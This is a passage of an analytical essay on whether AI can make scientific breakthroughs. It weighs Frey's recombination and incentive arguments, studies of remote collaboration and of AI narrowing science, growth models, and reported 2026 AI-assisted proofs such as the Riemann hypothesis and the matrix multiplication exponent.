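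For the argument about AI, the index's worst problem is that it would miss many breakthroughs that AI might make by recombining existing ideas. When a discovery joins existing ideas and later authors cite it along with them, it scores low, however much new research it leads to. The genome paper is one example. Another is the 1995 experiment that produced a Bose–Einstein condensate, an exotic state of matter, in sodium gas. It helped win Wolfgang Ketterle a share of a Nobel Prize, but it scores near the bottom because authors almost always cite it with the papers by Bose and Einstein that predicted the effect.

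### A penalty that may have disappeared

*Disrupting Science* also complicates the case against remote work. Chen and colleagues followed nearly 13 million teams from 1961 to 2020 and studied how their work changed when the same authors went from sharing an institution to working at different ones. They used a stricter definition of disruptive work, counting only papers with scores in the top tenth. On average, a team's chance of producing such work fell by 0.6 percentage points after its members moved apart, from a base of about 10 per cent.

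The effect reversed over the years covered by the average. It was negative in every period up to 2010, slightly positive but statistically indistinguishable from zero in the 2010s, and clearly positive after 2015. Chen and colleagues attribute the change to better tools, such as video calls and shared documents. They also found that the penalty was smaller where broadband was more common, but this result is only weakly significant.

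The headlines about the two studies appear to contradict each other. The University of Oxford's was *Long-distance collaboration makes scientific breakthroughs more likely*, and the Oxford Martin School's was *Remote collaborations deliver fewer scientific breakthroughs, says Oxford Martin research*.

The studies conflict partly because they define remote collaboration differently. Colleagues at the University of Pittsburgh and Carnegie Mellon, which are in the same city, count as together in one study and apart in the other. Lin and colleagues also split their regressions only at the year 2000, so they could not detect a change after 2010. Between their two periods, the penalty for papers shrank from 1.3 to 0.8 points, but the penalty for patents did not shrink. The reversal, meanwhile, depends on papers from after 2015, whose scores are the least settled because they had at most a few years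 to collect citations. Chen and colleagues compare papers within the same field and year, which helps only if remote papers gather citations at the same speed as others.

If the reversal is real, it changes what the research implies about AI. Frey said at the time of *Disrupting Science* that science might be at the start of a "new J-curve of research productivity", in which the gains from digital tools arrive late, as the gains from steam and electricity did. On that view, disappointing early results from a research tool are weak evidence of its eventual effect.

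### More projects or deeper ones

In his recent interviews, Frey draws a gloomier lesson from computers and the internet. They saved researchers days or weeks of waiting for material and connected them across the world. Yet, as Frey wrote in the *Financial Times*, annual labour productivity growth in advanced economies has fallen from around 2 per cent in the 1990s to about 0.8 per cent over the last ten years, and scientists now produce fewer breakthroughs per dollar than in the 1960s.

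Frey borrows his explanation from the economist Gary Becker, who noted that the more children parents have, the less they can invest in each. He told Info-Tech Research Group that a time-saving tool lets a researcher "dig deeper or just drill more holes". Universities reward publications, so researchers start more projects and give less attention to each. He cites large studies of inventive output in which people working on more projects were less likely to produce a breakthrough. He fears that academics have mostly chosen quantity since ChatGPT appeared.

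Running many projects is correlated with producing few breakthroughs, but people who run many projects also differ in other ways from those who run one. The claim that computers caused the extra projects is inferred from timing, and the claim that AI will do the same rests on an analogy with computers.

Frey's argument about incentives also assumes, without stating it, that the tool saves routine labour but leaves the thinking to the researcher, so that twice the projects means half the thought for each. If the tool halved all the work in every project, a researcher could run twice as many without doing any of them less thoroughly. The assumption fits a search engine reasonably well, but it fits less well if an AI system does some of the thinking. The argument therefore depends partly on Frey's other claim, that conceptual leaps remain human.

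### Whether AI is narrowing science

The largest test so far partly supports Frey. In *Artificial Intelligence Tools Expand Scientists' Impact but Contract Science's Focus* (2024), since published in *Nature*, Hao, Xu and colleagues examined 41.3 million papers in six natural sciences from 1980 to 2025. They trained a language model to recognise papers that used AI and found about 311,000, or 0.75 per cent. Scientists who used AI published three times as many papers a year as those who did not, received almost five times as many citations and became project leaders 1.37 years earlier.

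To measure breadth, Hao and colleagues represented each paper as a point in a mathematical space where similar papers lie close together. Batches of AI papers covered 4.63 per cent less of this space than batches of other papers. Papers that built on the same AI paper also cited one another 22 per cent less often than papers that built on the same non-AI paper, which suggests that many people were working on a popular problem without engaging with each other. The main reason seems to be that AI use was concentrated in areas that already had plenty of data.

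This resembles exploitation, but the comparison has limits. Scientists who write many papers have more chances to use AI in one of them, which may explain some of the threefold difference. Hao and colleagues compared scientists with similar early careers and still found an advantage for those who used AI, though they say they cannot fully establish cause. They found the narrowing by comparing AI papers with other papers, and did not measure whether science as a whole had narrowed. Papers that share any one technique might cluster in the same way. Most of the AI in the data is older machine learning that finds patterns in measurements, and the evidence on generative AI is preliminary. The study also left out mathematics and computer science, where most papers developing AI methods appear, so its results don't cover breadth in those two fields.

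Other recent work suggests that AI can encourage exploration. AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, supplied structures for proteins that had no known structure. Hill and Stein (2026), in *How Artificial Intelligence Shapes Science*, found that basic research on those proteins then rose by 15 to 40 per cent relative to proteins whose structures were already known, though early drug development had not yet followed. This is compatible with Hao and colleagues' result, because if researchers crowd into areas rich in data, a system that creates data elsewhere can draw them out. *Does Artificial Intelligence Advance Science?* (2026) likewise links AI use to more novel combinations of ideas and more citations, though the effect depends heavily on how researchers adopt it.

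## The case that AI is already making major discoveries

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei, who heads the AI company Anthropic, predicted a "compressed 21st century" in which AI would let biologists make 50 to 100 years of progress in 5 to 10. He was describing future systems that would be smarter than a Nobel laureate in most fields and run as millions of copies.

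Amodei accepted that intelligence does not remove every obstacle, since experiments on cells and animals take time and clinical trials take longer. But he argued that a few discoveries drive much of the progress in biology and that the same people often make several of them, which suggests that more talent would produce more discoveries. One of his examples was CRISPR, a bacterial immune system that scientists had known of since the 1980s. About 25 years passed before anyone turned it into a general tool for editing genes.

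Thomas Wolf, a co-founder of Hugging Face, drew the opposite lesson from CRISPR in his March 2025 essay *The Einstein AI Model*. Someone had to ask whether a bacterial defence could have a completely different use, and Wolf thought that training teaches models to answer questions well but not to ask questions like that one. He expected "yes-men on servers" rather than a data centre full of geniuses. His objection resembles Frey's but is harder to refute, because a model that proves a surprising theorem may still be answering a question that someone else posed.

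Amodei wrote in *The Adolescence of Technology* in January 2026 that AI of the kind he had described could be only one or two years away, though it might take much longer. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, who debated him at Davos that month, was more cautious. He expected AI to advance fastest in coding and mathematics, where a machine can check the output, and more slowly in natural science, which needs experiments. He thought coming up with the question or the theory was harder still.

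### How recombination alone could speed up growth

AI might matter enormously even if Frey is right that it only recombines existing ideas. The economist Martin Weitzman gave the reason in *Recombinant Growth* (1998), which models invention as pairing ideas, much as plant breeders cross varieties. A stock of *N* ideas contains *N*(*N* − 1)/2 pairs, so 100 ideas make 4,950 pairs and 200 make 19,900. Pairs that work join the stock as new ideas and can be paired again.

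There are soon more possible pairs of ideas than anyone can try. A research system that can test 1,000 pairs a year would test about a fifth of them in a year if it had 100 ideas, but only about a twentieth if it had 200. In Weitzman's model, growth therefore eventually depends on how much people invest in turning possible combinations into usable ones.

In *Artificial Intelligence and Scientific Discovery: A Model of Prioritized Search*, the economists Ajay Agrawal, John McHale and Alexander Oettl modelled how AI could relieve this limit. In their model, an AI system predicts which candidates are most likely to work, and researchers test the best ones first. If only one of 1,000 candidates works, testing them in random order takes about 500 attempts on average to find it, but if the AI ranks it among the top 20, researchers need at most 20.

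The gain depends on how well the system ranks combinations unlike any that have worked before, so Frey's worry about consensus applies here too. If the system ranks a strange but correct idea 900th, researchers with money for 50 tests will never reach it.

In *The Third Great Transition*, the economist Oded Galor (2026) explains why such a change might not show up in economic statistics until late. In his model, technological knowledge and AI capability can grow at the same rate for a long time while productivity growth stays steady. But capability keeps rising towards a threshold at which AI can innovate on its own. At 2 per cent a year, for instance, it would double every 35 years with no change in its growth rate. Past the threshold, AI improves itself, and growth either settles at a much higher rate or keeps accelerating.

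Galor's model weakens one of Frey's arguments, because the slow productivity growth Frey often cites would look much the same whether the threshold was near or far off. For the same reason, steady growth is not evidence that a threshold is near, or that one exists.

### What AI and people each did

The evidence from late 2026 is more direct. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson (2026) described a new algorithm for finding minimum spanning trees, the cheapest networks that connect a set of points, such as towns on a cable grid. The algorithm, posted by Sanjeev Khanna, Aaron Putterman and Junkai Song, makes no random choices, and its running time grows only in proportion to the size of the input. Researchers had sought such an algorithm for decades. Khanna, Putterman and Song wrote that the main ideas were "entirely generated by AI", specifically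 OpenAI's 6.2 Astra, with "minimal human intellectual intervention". They checked, simplified and clarified the argument.

People had a larger but less clearly defined part in the proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how far the distribution of prime numbers can stray from its expected pattern. Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced on 20 November that he had proved it while working with Claude, the company's AI model. *After the heroes* (McBurnett, 2026) quotes him as saying that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line". The proof is about 17 million lines of code in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every logical step. *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis* (Yates, 2026) reports that the organisations behind Lean confirmed the proof by the next day.

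OpenAI claims that an AI model also found the exponent of matrix multiplication, which measures how quickly the work of multiplying two *n*-by-*n* grids of numbers grows with *n*. The schoolbook method takes about *n*³ steps. *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (Maier, 2026) traces how mathematicians lowered the best known exponent from 3 to 2.81 in 1969 and to about 2.371 by 2024. The true exponent cannot be below 2, because the answer alone has *n*² entries, and many researchers expected it to be exactly 2.

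In October, OpenAI released a proof that an exponent of 9/4 is achievable, and on 24 November it released a proof that no lower exponent is possible. For *n* = 10,000, ignoring constant factors, an exponent of 9/4 means a billion steps, while an exponent of 2 would have meant 100 million.

The November proof supposes that a faster algorithm exists. Someone could then use it to repeatedly shrink a type of network that tests whether all the words in a list are different. Eventually the network would be smaller than a minimum size that the model proved separately, which is a contradiction. People contributed mostly afterwards, and mostly to the October result. Rafael Pass found an independent proof of it, and Alimzhan Amanov, Maxim van den Berg and Jeroen Zuiddam extended it to every number system of the relevant kind. Shpilka (2026) wrote *Exposition of OpenAI’s Matrix Multiplication in Exponent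 9/4*.

On the same day in November, OpenAI released a disproof of the polynomial Hirsch conjecture, which concerns polytopes, flat-sided shapes in any number of dimensions. The conjecture held that the number of edges one must follow to get from any corner of a polytope to any other never grows faster than some fixed power of the number of sides and dimensions. OpenAI's model constructed polytopes for which it does grow faster.

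In *The Polynomial Hirsch Conjecture Is False and Other Big News*, Kalai (2026) recalls that he posed this problem to an open online collaboration in 2010. Its members tried to prove the conjecture and to disprove it, but did neither. The same batch of OpenAI papers also resolved the sunflower conjecture, which he had posed to a similar collaboration.

### Departing from what experts expected

The 9/4 result counts against the claim that models follow the consensus of their training data. Aaronson (2026) recalled on 25 November that colleagues had often expressed "extreme confidence" that the exponent was 2. A language model asked about it in 2025 would probably have repeated their view, but a year later an AI model proved them wrong. A bias in a model's default answers therefore does not necessarily limit what it can conclude by working on a problem.

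The result is a less dramatic reversal than Galileo's for two reasons. Aaronson had doubted the common view because he saw no strong argument for it, so the consensus was a widespread hunch rather than a conclusion from evidence. The October proof had also made 9/4 a natural candidate. Amanov and his colleagues had shown that this kind of argument could go no lower, although another method might have gone lower.

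The Jacobian conjecture gives a cleaner example of a model going against the general direction of a field. It dates from 1939 and concerns maps that use polynomials to move every point in space to another point. If such a map stretches volume by the same non-zero factor everywhere, the conjecture held, then another polynomial map can undo it. Mathematicians had mostly tried to prove this. In July 2026, as the Chinese news site Guancha (2026) reported, Anthropic's Claude Fable found a short counterexample. With *u* standing for 1 + *xy*, and *w* for *u*²*z* + (3*u* + 1)*y*², it sends the point (*x*, *y*, *z*) to (*P*, *Q*, *R*):

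P = uw

Q = y + 3xw

R = x(2 − 3xy − x²z)

The map's volume factor is −2 everywhere, and the minus sign indicates a mirror-image flip. But the map sends both (1, −1, 5) and (0, 2, −16) to (0, 2, 0), so it can't be reversed. The idea of looking for a counterexample, however, came from a person. Akhil Mathew raised it in conversation with Alpöge, who passed the task to Claude. Wolf would say that Mathew asked the important question.

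Not every AI result has surprised the experts. AI proved a conjecture by Aaronson and Andris Ambainis about the limits of quantum computers. The proof ruled out a kind of speed-up that most researchers had not believed in, according to Aaronson (2026) in *Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture proved! (By AI, of course)*. There was no consensus on the polynomial Hirsch conjecture. Huiberts writes in *The poly Hirsch conjecture is solved! And strongly poly LP!* that some of her colleagues expected it to be true and some false, while most would not have bet either way.

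### New ideas or skilled recombination

Mathematicians have so far found more recombination than new concepts in the AI proofs they have understood. The best-studied case is the quasi-Riemann hypothesis, a weaker version of the Riemann hypothesis that OpenAI's model proved in October. The proof uncovered hidden connections between old concepts, according to Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026). Mathematicians had long assumed that a proof would need new ones. Alexander Dunn, whose own techniques the model used, called the proof "a surprising synthesis of well-known ideas".

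Frey could take this as support for his view that AI recombines, but the result was also a breakthrough by most standards. Maksym Radziwiłł, another number theorist whose techniques the proof uses, said that the vast majority of the Riemann hypothesis's consequences follow from the weaker version. If a synthesis of familiar ideas can achieve that much, we cannot use Frey's distinction between recombining and leaping to predict which problems AI will be unable to solve.

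Aaronson had a similar first impression of two AI proofs of a major conjecture about algebraic computation, known as VP ≠ VNP. Both finish with diagonalisation, a nineteenth-century method that constructs something different from every item on a list, which he called "the oldest trick in the book". But both first use a highly non-trivial form of compression, and he was still working out how they avoid obstacles that had stopped earlier attempts.

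Any verdict based on these cases may be biased, because people will first work through the proofs closest to familiar methods. Nobody can yet say which ideas the full Riemann proof contains, and the mathematician Kevin Buzzard said, "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran past 250,000 pages, and he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop" (quoted in Romero, 2026, *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics*).

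De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that this is a reason not to call it a proof, because a proof should give people insight. Their objection does not cast doubt on the theorem. Terence Tao took a more practical view in his 2026 lecture to the International Congress of Mathematicians. *Assessing LLMs' mathematical abilities requires understanding the various mechanisms of mathematical creativity* (2026) summarises him as saying that AI was already strong at generating proofs and improving quickly at checking them, but that people were still needed to explain the results and build them into the body of mathematics.

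A breakthrough opens a new line of work, and the Riemann proof partly does this even though nobody understands it. Mathematicians had already proved hundreds of theorems of the form "if the Riemann hypothesis is true, then…", and Yates points out that the new proof confirms them. Mathematicians can build on those theorems without reading the proof. But they can't use any new methods in its 17 million lines until someone identifies them.

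### A robotic laboratory

The evidence from experimental science is less clear-cut. In February 2026, OpenAI and the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks reported that GPT-5, connected to a robotic laboratory, had reduced the cost of making a protein outside living cells by 40 per cent. The model proposed mixtures of ingredients, robots prepared and measured them, and the model used the results to plan the next round. The system tested more than 36,000 mixtures.

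This shows that AI can learn from physical experiments as well as text, which Frey's imaginary model of 1900 could not do. But people set the target, and the result made a known process cheaper, which is exploitation in Frey's terms. It is much closer to prioritised search than to the discovery of CRISPR.

### How Frey could reply

Frey could reply that people posed all the famous problems. This reply would extend a question he and Osborne asked in 2023, "For what should you optimise?", though he has not applied it to the 2026 proofs. The reply has some support among mathematicians. In *Evaluating mathematical merit*, Guo (2026) includes choosing the problem and creating concepts among the contributions people should get credit for.

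But mathematicians do not usually hold it against a proof that someone else posed the problem. No one thinks less of Andrew Wiles for proving a theorem that Pierre de Fermat had stated more than three centuries earlier. Models also have to formulate smaller problems along the way. *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the November matrix proof contained the answer to an open question about how large a circuit must be to tell whether all items in a list are different. Nobody had asked the model to answer that question, and nobody at OpenAI noticed that it had until two outside mathematicians read the paper, so people still had to recognise what the result was worth.

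Another possible reply is that mathematics is unusually easy to check. Frey has made the general argument, though about productivity rather than discovery. In his May 2026 essay for Social Europe, he described a "verification tax". The benefit of an AI draft, he argued, is the time it saves minus the time someone spends making sure it can be trusted. He cited a study in which AI raised the productivity of customer-support staff by about 14 per cent, and a trial in which it slowed experienced programmers by about 19 per cent, largely because of the time they spent prompting, waiting and correcting. He concluded that AI speeds up work where errors do little harm and output is easy to test.

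The autumn's results fit that pattern very well. Lean checks proofs with little human effort, so a model can make thousands of failed attempts and waste only computing power. With a drug candidate, an error may not become apparent until a clinical trial. This reply is a large concession, however, because it explains where AI succeeds by how easily results can be checked, not by any inability to depart from consensus. If ease of testing is what matters, better simulations and robotic laboratories should extend AI's reach.

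Frey, who has long argued that lasting growth requires new industries, could also point out that none has followed. The mathematicians largely agree with him about the facts. Yates does not expect the Riemann proof to produce some magical new technology, and Maier says that the 9/4 result will not change practical computing. Huiberts reports that an AI system she asked put the smallest polytope in the Hirsch disproof at 10^(10^19) dimensions.

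The absence of an industry within weeks is weak evidence, though, because by Frey's own account British growth came decades after the first machines. Pure mathematics rarely leads to industries quickly, whether people or AI produce it. It can open new lines of research much sooner, and the papers that Pass, Shpilka and others wrote within weeks of the October matrix result suggest that the result has already done so.
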